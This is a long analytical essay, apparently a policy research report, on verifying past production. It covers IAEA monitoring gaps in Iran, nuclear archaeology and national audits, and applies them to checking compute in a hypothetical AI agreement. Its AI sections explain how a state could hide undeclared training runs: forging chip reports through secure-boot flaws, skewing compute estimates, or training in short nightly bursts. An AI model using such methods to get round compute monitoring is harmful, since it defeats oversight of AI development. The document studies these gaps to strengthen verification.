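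Two months later, in another report titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency added uranium concentrate to the list. It expected to be able to establish a new baseline "in time", but this would take considerable work, and the baseline would remain uncertain, more so the longer the gap lasted. The agency would not be able to rule out that Iran had worked at a very different rate after the cameras were gone.

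By September 2025, the IAEA no longer considered the missing history recoverable. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

The 2022 and 2025 statements are compatible. Inspectors can set a new baseline by counting what Iran shows them and monitoring it from then on, even if they never find out what Iran made between 2021 and the new count. The baseline then has to include an allowance for whatever Iran might not have shown them.

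### How fast the uncertainty grows

The allowance depends on how much the state could have made:

largest possible stock = last verified stock + (production capacity × time without monitoring)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for Iran. Inspectors verify 1,000 finished rotors, one for each centrifuge, and then lose access. The known workshop can make at most 100 a month. When the inspectors return, the state declares that it made only 40 a month and shows them exactly as many rotors as that rate would have produced.

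| Months without monitoring | Declared stock | Largest possible stock | Rotors that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,240 | 1,600 | 360 |
| 12 | 1,480 | 2,200 | 720 |
| 24 | 1,960 | 3,400 | 1,440 |

After a six-month gap in monitoring at this imaginary workshop, inspectors can confirm all 1,240 declared rotors and still be unable to rule out another 360. That would be enough for an installation like the one at Natanz in autumn 2022, where Iran was enriching uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent with two linked groups of centrifuges, at most 328 machines in total.

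The table assumes that capacity stays the same, which inspectors can't confirm without visiting. If the state opened a second workshop of the same size after a year, the largest possible stock at 24 months would be 4,600 instead of 3,400. A long gap makes both terms in the brackets uncertain, so the range can grow more than proportionally with the length of the gap.

Iran's heavy water is a real, though rough, example of the same calculation. In 2017 Iran told the IAEA that its plant could make no more than 20 tonnes a year. At that rate, the plant could have made up to about 86 tonnes between February 2021 and Israel's attack in June 2025. If the sealed recordings are reliable, they would account for everything up to June 2022, and the unknown part would fall to about 60 tonnes. Commercial satellite images can narrow the range further, because they showed that the plant had shut down for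 major maintenance in the summer of 2022, when it presumably made very little.

### Uranium can be recounted more easily than rotors

The loss of the cameras affected the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's declared uranium much less. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and could measure the enriched uranium once operators had taken it out of the machinery, but they could only estimate the amount still inside. The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025. A year later, it reported that it had verified 432.9 kg of this when it made the calculation. The remaining 8 kg contained under 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

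If inspectors regained access to this material, they could weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and compare the result with a figure they trusted. If they found a shortfall, it might be hard to tell whether the missing material had been removed or destroyed in the bombing.

Inspectors have no such figure for rotors. They could count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, more than 20,000 before the attacks, but not those that Iran had made and never installed. Rotor production is also easy to move. On 22 January 2022 inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj, which stopped production there, and two days later they were setting up cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan (IAEA 2022). In April they installed cameras at another workshop, at Natanz, the day before production was due to start. Iran told the agency about both moves. An undeclared workshop could be equally small, and rotors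 give off no radiation that might help inspectors find them.

Checking how much carbon fibre Iran used might have helped, because each rotor tube made from it takes a predictable amount. But Iran had already been using carbon fibre that the IAEA had not monitored, and by 2022 the agency could not tell how much. Information from foreign suppliers might fill part of this gap, as it did in Libya, although Iran made its own rotors, which Libya never managed to do.

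Inspectors can count drums of uranium concentrate, as they did at Sabha in Libya, but that shows only how much is present. Iran stopped telling the IAEA in February 2021 how much concentrate it produced or bought, so the IAEA could not check whether some of it had gone to an undeclared conversion plant.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, a dispute that went back to 2019. So the baseline from the years of the deal had never been complete. On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later.

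The IAEA's knowledge of different parts of the programme now stopped at very different dates:

| Part of the programme | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| Enrichment plant, Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuel | 17 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
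| Uranium concentrate | February 2021 |

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency could see from satellite images that the enrichment plants were heavily damaged, but it could no longer establish where the enriched uranium was. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister had written that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved.

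The earlier gap makes this one worse because inspectors don't know how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021, so they can't put a limit on how much uranium a hidden plant might have enriched since June 2025. Iran had about 6 tonnes of uranium enriched up to 5 percent that such a plant could use as feed. Before the attacks, its stock of 60 percent uranium had grown by 32.3 kg in less than four weeks, so a surviving plant of comparable capacity could add nearly a significant quantity each month. Nobody outside Iran has shown that such a plant exists.

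The bombing may also have destroyed evidence. Attacks hit centrifuge workshops at Karaj and Isfahan and the heavy water plant. Inspectors had stored the removed monitoring equipment at the sites where it once operated, so some of it, and perhaps some of the recordings, may be gone. Iran could also say the bombing destroyed any missing rotors, and inspectors would have to check that claim against the wreckage.

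### Access in 2026 and Iran's reasons

Access improved for a while in autumn 2025. Under an agreement signed in Cairo in September, IAEA inspectors visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not touched (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the IAEA Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026 the agency saw on satellite images that there was regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched new attacks.

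In early June, inspectors returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Later that month, Grossi indicated that they would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. Iran replied that the visits would happen only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). No final agreement has followed. In November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Bushehr was again the only place inspectors had visited during the quarter.

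Iran now argues against resuming inspections mainly on security grounds. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes an Iranian statement that there is no "solid guarantee" that inspection findings won't be used for further attacks, since the United States sits on the IAEA's Board and would see the findings. Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. In February it had told the IAEA that the attacks and threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

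The IAEA holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Grossi has repeatedly said that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites. The agency has the better legal case. The safety argument is harder to dismiss, because two states have bombed facilities that Iran had declared, and the location of 440 kg of HEU would be valuable to anyone planning another raid. That argument is less convincing for the undamaged facilities, whose locations everyone already knows. Besides the Bushehr reactors, the June 2025 attacks left ten of these facilities untouched, and inspectors have not returned to them since the war resumed.

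### A refusal and a technical flaw

Iran chose to end the monitoring, which is weak evidence about what it was doing, although a state may also withhold access as a bargaining tool or out of fear. In the hypothetical AI agreement whose chip reports turned out to be forgeable, neither state had refused anything. The flaw in the chips might be nobody's fault, and discovering it gives inspectors no reason to suspect one state more than the other.

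That should make cooperation easier, since both states could want to clear themselves, but it may make the gap harder to measure. The IAEA knew the exact day it lost access in Iran, and it had verified the stocks shortly before. A flaw in a chip could have been exploitable since the chip was installed, so the last trustworthy count might be the one made before monitoring began. If the states kept adding chips during those years, the range of possible undeclared computing would also widen faster than in the rotor example.

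## Measured traces and national audits: how closely past production can be known

Iran's missing rotors are hard to count partly because making a rotor leaves little behind to measure. Making plutonium leaves much more, because the neutrons that create it also change the structure of the reactor, and those changes remain after the operators remove the fuel. Researchers call the use of such traces, together with waste and records, nuclear archaeology. The Federation of American Scientists called for research on it in 1991. The field's best-tested method works on graphite reactors like the one at Yongbyon.

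The United States and Britain have also audited their own stocks, with full access to their files. Their results suggest how large gaps in the accounts can be when nobody is trying to deceive the auditors.

### The graphite method

A graphite reactor is a stack of graphite blocks with up to 2,000 fuel channels running through it. Operators replace the fuel many times, but the blocks normally stay for the life of the reactor. Some neutrons from the fuel turn uranium-238 into plutonium, and others pass into the graphite. The fluence, which is the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre of a block, therefore indicates how much plutonium the nearby fuel has made.

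In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed measuring the long-lived radioactive atoms that neutrons create in the permanent parts of a reactor core. He thought this could give a reactor's lifetime plutonium production to within about 10 percent, though he admitted that the figure might seem optimistic. The laboratory work would be accurate to a few percent, and most of the error would come from the reactor's design details, its operating record and the computer model.

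PNNL began developing the idea in 1992 and changed what the laboratory measures. The number of new atoms depends on how much of the original impurity the graphite contained, and this varies even within a single piece, as Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report*, explain. The ratio between two isotopes of the same element avoids the problem, because nature fixes the ratio at the start. Boron is a simple example. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio falls as the exposure rises:

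boron-10 ÷ boron-11 = 0.248 × e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the fluence and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs a neutron, about 3.84 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres.

| Fluence (neutrons per square centimetre) | Ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 |
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.169 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.036 |
| 1 × 10²¹ | 0.005 |

A sample with a boron-10 to boron-11 ratio of 0.036 has received a fluence of about 5 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, however much boron it contained. A powerful reactor uses up its boron-10 within a few years, so analysts then measure titanium, which absorbs neutrons nearly 500 times less readily.

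*A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes the rest of the procedure. A cutting machine inside a fuel channel takes plugs of graphite about a centimetre wide from known positions. The laboratory measures the isotope ratios, and a model of one channel and its surrounding graphite converts them into grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel. At BEPO, an early British reactor, the estimate for one spot was about 0.16 grams per centimetre. Neutrons become scarcer from the middle of a core towards its edges, so analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional curve through all the samples, then add up the plutonium along the full length of the fuel.

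Inspectors have to know where in the core each sample came from. A state that took the core apart and piled up the blocks would leave the isotope ratios intact but make them much harder to use. North Korea did something similar with its fuel rods in 1994.

### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

PNNL's main test took place between 1995 and 1997 on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the reactor's design and fuel management history, but withheld its plutonium records until the laboratory had produced an estimate. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002) report in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* that the team used the titanium in 90 samples to estimate that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 percent. The operator's figure was within 0.3 percent of the estimate.

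Such close agreement was partly luck, unless the team had overstated its error. An estimate with a standard error of 5.2 percent should land within 0.3 percent of the truth only about one time in twenty. Titanium was also so scarce in the samples that the analysts needed statistical corrections for bias. The 5.2 percent error is therefore a safer guide to the method's accuracy at the next reactor. For 3.63 tonnes, that error is 189 kg, or more than twenty significant quantities. The method could easily expose a state that had declared half its production, but it could not verify a large power reactor's accounts to within the amount of material needed for one bomb.

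Information from the operator also helped. PNNL calculated that with about 30 samples and very little information about how a reactor had run, the error would be around 7 percent. With good information, it might fall to 2.55 percent.

Contamination is another difficulty. Reid and colleagues tested whether traces of uranium in graphite could serve as an indicator for reactors that had run only briefly or at low power. The physics worked, and uranium provides six different ratios, all of which a forger would have to make consistent. But two of the three types of unused graphite they chose had picked up stray uranium in storage at Hanford, the American plutonium site, and machining the surfaces did not reliably remove it. Inspectors should expect the same at any site where people have handled uranium for decades.

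Wood and colleagues wanted to apply the method to Russia, which made all its weapons plutonium in thirteen graphite reactors. One Russian expert gave two estimates of the total a few weeks apart, 125 and 150 tonnes. If inspectors could measure each reactor's production to within 5 percent, and the errors were independent, the error in the total would be 5 percent divided by the square root of 13, or about 1.4 percent.

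That is probably too hopeful. In their own calculation for a single reactor, most of the 2.55 percent error comes from uncertainty in how readily the various atoms absorb neutrons. All thirteen estimates would use the same physical data, so this error would not average out, though they acknowledge that the estimates would not be completely independent. Some Russian reactors have also had leaks or melted fuel, which can contaminate the graphite. The method estimates how much plutonium a reactor made, but a reprocessing plant recovers only about 95 to 99 percent of it. Even so, an error of 3 or 4 tonnes would be a great improvement on a disagreement of 25 tonnes.

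### Reactors without graphite

The method has been less accurate elsewhere. Cliff, Frank and colleagues (2005), in *Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor*, tried it on a small water-moderated research reactor in Michigan. They took five samples from plates beside the core and estimated how much energy the reactor had produced since the plates were installed. The preliminary average was about 16 percent too high.

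Boron and chlorine gave almost the same answer at each of the five points, but the answers ranged from about 4,700 megawatt-days at one end to 6,100 at the other. The isotope measurements were therefore probably sound and the reactor model, which left out the operators' known scheme for loading fuel, was probably wrong. An inspector without reliable operating records could easily make the same kind of mistake without knowing it.

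Heavy-water reactors matter more for weapons, because Israel, India and Pakistan have relied on them. They have no graphite, but many have an aluminium vessel around the fuel channels that, like the graphite blocks, stays in place. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, simulated sampling this vessel in a Canadian reactor of the type that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. They found several usable isotope ratios but had no real samples from such a reactor, and they called for a full-scale trial. Even better sampling may not show whether a reactor made plutonium or tritium, another weapons material that some heavy-water reactors have produced. Fetter warned that the fluence alone can hardly distinguish the two.

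### Enrichment plants

Enrichment plants have no physical record of total production as convenient as a reactor's graphite, because the uranium passes through and leaves. Fetter therefore turned to the tails. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and moves towards the enriched end even faster. A plant making HEU needs more stages than one making reactor fuel, so it leaves less uranium-234 in the tails. If the tails contain 0.2 percent uranium-235, they should contain about 7.2 parts per million of uranium-234 when the product is reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent, and about 6.4 when it is HEU enriched to 90 percent.

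A laboratory can easily detect that difference of about 12 percent, but the uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 percent, so inspectors also need to know what the plant used as feed. A plant that draws off reactor fuel and HEU at the same time leaves tails with an intermediate value, which could fit several histories. Recycled uranium from reactors complicates the calculation further.

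The state could also hide the tails from its HEU production and show inspectors the rest. Fetter calculated that the United States would have to hide 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium to conceal a tenth of its HEU production, but a small programme would have far less to hide. The tails can reveal what kind of product a plant made, but estimating the total still requires measuring all of them well, and South Africa's half-tonne uncertainty showed that this is difficult.

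### Separating two campaigns in one waste tank

*Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* simulates mixed reprocessing waste to test whether a state has left a campaign out of its declaration. In this hypothetical case, the state declares that ten years ago it reprocessed fuel with a burn-up of 1,800 megawatt-days per tonne. It hides a campaign from thirty years ago, in which the fuel had a burn-up of 800 megawatt-days per tonne and contained plutonium better suited to weapons. One tank holds the waste from both, 40 percent from the declared campaign and 60 percent from the hidden one.

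A reactor simulation can predict the waste from any given history. Inspectors need to go the other way, so the computer tries many histories and favours those whose predicted waste resembles the sample. It weighs them with Bayes' theorem:

probability of a history given the waste ∝ probability of the waste given that history × prior probability of the history

The state's declaration informs the prior probability. The calculation worked without a declaration, but when the analysts treated the declared campaign as roughly true, the uncertainty about the hidden one fell by 30 to 50 percent, so a partly honest declaration can help inspectors find what it omits.

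The case was easy in several respects. There were five unknowns and five measured isotopes. A third campaign would add three more unknowns (its age, its burn-up and its share of the tank), so inspectors would probably have to measure more isotopes. The same reactor model also seems to have been used both to generate the waste data and to interpret them, so the test excluded the sort of modelling error that spoiled the Michigan result. The method gives only the proportions of a mixture, and to calculate kilograms of plutonium, inspectors would also have to know the total amount of waste, including any the state had moved. According to the 2024 article, the work is a feasibility study, and the wider set of methods is expected to need at least another decade of development.

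### What the methods could settle in North Korea

If North Korea let inspectors sample the graphite at Yongbyon, they could probably estimate the reactor's lifetime plutonium production fairly well. For example, a 5 percent error on an estimate of 60 kg would be 3 kg, less than the 8 or 9 kg in dispute from before 1992.

But the graphite would not show when the operators changed the fuel. If they secretly replaced the core in 1989 and then ran the reactor at the same power as before, the fluence by 1994 would be much the same as if they had kept the original core. To find a missing 8 kg, inspectors would have to subtract from the total all the plutonium in the fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 and later. They would need good figures for that fuel, from records or from the waste, and the errors would add up. The waste might reveal an extra campaign from around 1989 if inspectors could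 distinguish it from all the later ones. The two methods together have a reasonable chance of settling the old dispute, though neither is likely to do so alone.

They would do much less to establish how many weapons North Korea could have, because most of that uncertainty comes from HEU. The 2024 article assumes a rough stock of 35 kg of plutonium, uncertain by 10 percent, and 750 kg of HEU, uncertain by 20 percent. At 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU per warhead, the uncertainty is about seven warheads, six of them from the HEU.

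### What the United States and Britain found in their own books

The US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium in 1996, which listed 2.8 tonnes as unaccounted for, and updated it in 2012. The update reported a measured stock of 95.4 tonnes, 2.4 tonnes less than the records implied, according to *Deferred Verification* (2017), a study by Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That gap equals 300 significant quantities, or about 300 bombs' worth. Some or all of the missing plutonium may never have existed, so the gap does not mean that any was stolen. About two-thirds of the difference in the 1996 account dated from before the late 1960s, when reactor calculations and measuring instruments were worse. The department also blamed material stuck in pipes, unmeasured spills and rounding errors.

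The estimate of plutonium in waste has changed by more than the gap in the account. In 1996 the department estimated that 3.4 tonnes had gone into waste. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* puts the amount discarded by 2009 at about 12.7 tonnes, more than a tenth of all the plutonium the country had produced or acquired. Officials already knew about 3.7 tonnes of this but had not classed it as waste, which leaves an increase of 5.6 tonnes. If all of that had already been in the waste in 1996, counting it would have turned a shortage of 2.8 tonnes into a surplus of the same size. A small gap in a national account may therefore only mean that large errors cancel out.

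American HEU shows a difference of about 3 tonnes, or only 0.3 percent of production. But the government first announced that it had made 994 tonnes and later corrected this to 1,045, adding about fifty times as much HEU as South Africa ever made. The first number came from management reports and the second from the detailed accounting records.

Britain's audited stock of HEU was 21.86 tonnes, 220 kg more than the 21.64 tonnes its records implied. A surplus shows as clearly as a shortage that the records are wrong somewhere. The Ministry of Defence explained that staff had destroyed a considerable number of the early records. Some surviving papers gave rounded figures, or numbers with no unit of mass.

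An outside inspector should expect gaps at least this large from an honest state with a big, old programme. UNIDIR expects the differences in other nuclear-armed states to be comparable and probably larger. A state could therefore hide a tonne of plutonium in accounts that looked no worse than the American ones. Physical methods would not resolve a discrepancy of this size, since an error of 2 percent on 100 tonnes is 2 tonnes. They are more useful for checking whether the records are wildly false.

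Smaller programmes are easier to reconstruct. Canada separated about 17 kg of plutonium in its early years and later made about 250 kg in fuel for the United States. Canada gave the IAEA more than 300,000 pages of documents. In 2005, five years after Canada's Additional Protocol took effect, the agency drew the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

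### Deferred verification

Podvig and Rodgers argue that disarmament doesn't have to wait for a reconstruction of past production, which for a large programme can take decades and still leave a gap of tonnes. They reason that a state probably knows the amount of material in its weapons almost to the gram, because weapons can be counted and their contents are documented. The large uncertainties are in production plants, waste and old transfers.

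They would divide a state's nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment contains the weapons, their components and any other material the state wants to keep secret. The state declares exactly how much material this segment holds and may never add more. Inspectors do not enter it, except perhaps to confirm that it contains no production plants. Everything else is in the open segment, where inspectors count material and begin reconstructing past production.

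Suppose a state declares 30,000 kg of plutonium in its closed segment. As it dismantles weapons over the following decades, it converts the plutonium to an unclassified form, and inspectors measure each batch as it leaves. When the batches add up to 30,000 kg, the closed segment should be empty, and inspectors go in to check. They never have to examine a weapon or know how many there were. The first reductions don't have to wait for the work on past production, which continues in the meantime.

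The most obvious way to cheat is to declare too little. If the state had 32,000 kg of plutonium but declared 30,000 kg, it could keep 2,000 kg after the process ended. Podvig and Rodgers answer that inspectors would notice a significant discrepancy in the production history and would find any extra material when they entered the closed segment. But the state could move the extra plutonium to a secret site first, and the American audit shows that a discrepancy of about 2 tonnes can remain unresolved after years of honest work. Podvig and Rodgers concede that inspectors could never be certain of catching a deliberate deception. They are right that the state could not be sure of escaping detection either, but this may not reassure its rivals.

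A state could also declare its production correctly but exaggerate its losses. The United States records, to the gram, how much plutonium it buries at a repository in New Mexico, but nobody can check the figure once the containers are underground. The amount of material used up in nuclear tests is equally hard to verify. The proposal includes no good solution to this problem beyond cooperation and time.

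These weaknesses matter little while the United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads, because hidden material for a few hundred more would not change much. They become much more important once few warheads remain. The 2024 article gives the example of a country with 300 weapons left and enough other material for 1,000 more, give or take 300, which makes the uncertainty as large as the arsenal. Podvig and Rodgers accept that states would want much more confidence before making deep cuts, so their proposal only postpones the need to reconstruct past production.

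Postponing verification also risks losing evidence. The isotope ratios in graphite last almost indefinitely, but reactor cores and paper files may not. An agreement that defers verification should require states to preserve their reactor cores, waste samples and operating records from the first day.

An AI agreement could borrow part of this arrangement by letting states keep their most sensitive models in a closed segment at first. The final check would be much weaker, though, because a state could delete every declared model in front of inspectors and still have copies elsewhere.

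## Records of past computing

In the imaginary agreement between two rival states, a flaw in the AI chips cast doubt on two years of signed reports. To set a new baseline, inspectors need to know which chips each state held, what those chips did, which models they trained and where copies of the weights went. Inspectors could learn only some of this from a visit today.

| | What a visit today can show | What needs a history |
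|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many are at the declared sites | When each one arrived, and which ones have left |
| Chip time | Nothing | What every chip was doing for two years |
| Models | The models the state presents | Whether it trained any others |
| Copies of weights | The copies the state presents | Whether anyone made more |

Inspectors who count chips also need to know when each one arrived. Suppose they find 100,000 chips, and the state says that half of them arrived at the start of July. If that half actually arrived at the start of January, the state had a third more computing that year than it admits. The supplier's shipping papers could settle the date, much as foreign producers' papers confirmed Libya's uranium imports. Inspectors also have to ask about chips the state no longer has, because a chip sold last month may have run for most of the two years.

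Copies of model weights are the hardest to trace. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, less than half of a 2-terabyte drive that Baker and colleagues price at $90. Network logs might show that somebody copied that much data, but they would not show somebody carrying a drive out of the building.

Inspectors therefore have a better chance of finding out whether a forbidden model ever existed than of finding every copy. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Baker and colleagues note that chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms, which take up hardly any space. So the investigation depends mostly on what the chips were doing, which nobody can go back and count.

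### Records that fail with the chips

Each signed report certified how a chip had produced a result, which helped to show that the declaration was correct. For the reports to show that it was also complete, the agreement relied on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. Baker and colleagues suggest that such software could stop an operator from skipping or deleting a report. Anyone who got around secure boot could falsify a run or leave it out.

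Flaws like this are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in chip security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD.

Inspectors may still be able to use some records from the two years, but they have to check what produced each one. A monthly summary compiled from the signed reports has the same flaw as the reports. Telemetry, the chip's own readings of its power, temperature and clock speed, may be no better, because somebody who could replace the chip's software could probably alter the readings too. The log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, comes from different software on a different machine. An electricity bill comes from another company and doesn't depend on the chips' security.

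Some of the signed reports might also be worth keeping, because a forger in this example needed physical access to a chip. If cameras and seals show that nobody opened a particular rack, the reports from its chips are still decent evidence, provided the cameras didn't rely on the same broken chips to sign their recordings.

Even records that don't depend on the chips may depend on the state. The operator writes the scheduler log, and the state may own the power company. South Africa's operating records were credible largely because the people who wrote them had no reason to deceive anyone, but parties to an AI agreement would know from the first day that inspectors might read their logs. Inspectors also dated the paper and ink of the South African records, whereas anyone who controls a computer can change the date on a file.

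The two states could have reduced this problem by exchanging a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, like those the inspectors in Iraq calculated for hard drives. A state could still have forged its logs, but it would have had to do so the same day, before it knew what inspectors would ask or which other records would survive to contradict them.

### Two ways to calculate a training run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give two formulas for the compute of a training run. One uses facts about the hardware:

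training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

The other uses facts about the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Some models use only part of them at each step, and only that part counts. Tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the weights, which gives the 6.

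For Llama 3.1 405B, the model formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A fuller calculation, which includes the extra operations needed to process long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 percent more, so the short formula is a good approximation. The comparison doesn't test the hardware formula, because both figures come from the design of the model and its training data.

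Meta trained the model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Utilisation in large training runs is usually between 20 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, the chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 134 days at 20 percent and 45 days at 60 percent. Large runs typically last two to four months, so none of these durations would look very odd. Inspectors therefore need records of the actual dates and utilisation to use the hardware formula as a check.

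Erben and colleagues present a comparison of the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, give or take 0.68. Other research they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They suggest that a regulator treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence that a developer has broken the rules.

That leaves a developer a lot of room to under-report. The study also recommends combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which is always closer to the smaller number. Suppose a run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and the developer reports one estimate honestly but gives 0.4 × 10²⁵ for the other. The two differ by a factor of 5, which is not enough to prompt questions, and their harmonic mean is 0.67 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. A regulator could still ask to see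 the calculations, as the study advises, but an inspector who suspects cheating should start from the larger number.

Erben and colleagues admit that comparing estimates cannot detect fraud if the developer supplies all the figures, so they look for outside evidence. A regulator could estimate chip hours from the energy used in training, or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. A customer who had tens of thousands of closely linked chips for months has probably trained a large model. The rental gives only an upper limit on the size of the run, and is weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies.

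Finding undeclared runs is harder. The study proposes that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators map the large clusters, which overlaps with the search for undeclared data centres. Regulators could also use a model's test results to estimate how much compute it probably needed, which would at least show whether the model was suspiciously good for its declared size. However, Sam McCandlish, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A good result may therefore come from a new method that the developer has kept secret.

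### Adding up a year of chip time

Compute accounting can show that the list of declared runs is complete if the declared work took up so much of the chips' time that too little was left for a large secret run. Checking the declared runs one by one cannot show this.

Take the 100,000 chips again, and suppose that they were all present for a whole year. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the state says that average utilisation was 40 percent. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is:

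100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million × 0.40 ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations

The state declares training runs and other work that add up to exactly this. Whether the balance is sound depends on the utilisation.

| True average utilisation | Operations performed | Undeclared operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 0 |
| 42 percent | 1.32 × 10²⁷ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 45 percent | 1.42 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

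An error of five percentage points hides about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a lot of computing by the standards of 2026. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for larger models, but a five-point error could still hide an entire frontier model.

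A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy this cluster for 29 days, or raise its average utilisation for the year by about three points. A run of 10²⁵, the threshold in the AI Act, would take less than three days. In discussing how temperature affects chips, Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. One percent of this cluster's operations for the year is 1.3 × 10²⁵, and inspectors could hardly expect to know the average utilisation of past work to better than one percent.

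backslashN calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. For a yearly balance of a large cluster, this seems right. The balance works much better where the forbidden run is large compared with the chips. With only 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days, and no dispute over utilisation could hide it.

Shorter accounting periods also help. A secret run that used the whole cluster for 29 days would leave almost no other work in that month's records. The state could avoid this by using 8,000 chips all year, but a separate balance for each building might reveal them. It could also train on every chip for two hours a night, saving a checkpoint each time, and reach about 10²⁶ operations in a year. Inspectors would need hourly records to catch that.

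Baker and colleagues describe three versions of compute accounting for use with sensors outside the chips. The simplest assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The inspectors assume a high utilisation so that a state can't gain hidden time by working more efficiently than they expect. This can make an honest state look guilty. If they assume 50 percent and the true figure was 40 percent, the declared work accounts for only 80 percent of the cluster's 876 million chip hours. The state then has to explain 175 million hours in which it did nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a state to run its chips more efficiently, which is reasonable for future monitoring but can't change past work. For past work, rerunning some of the declared code on the same kind of chip and measuring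 the utilisation would be fairer. Replaying part of a training run could provide this measurement as a by-product.

In another version, inspectors estimate operations from electricity:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

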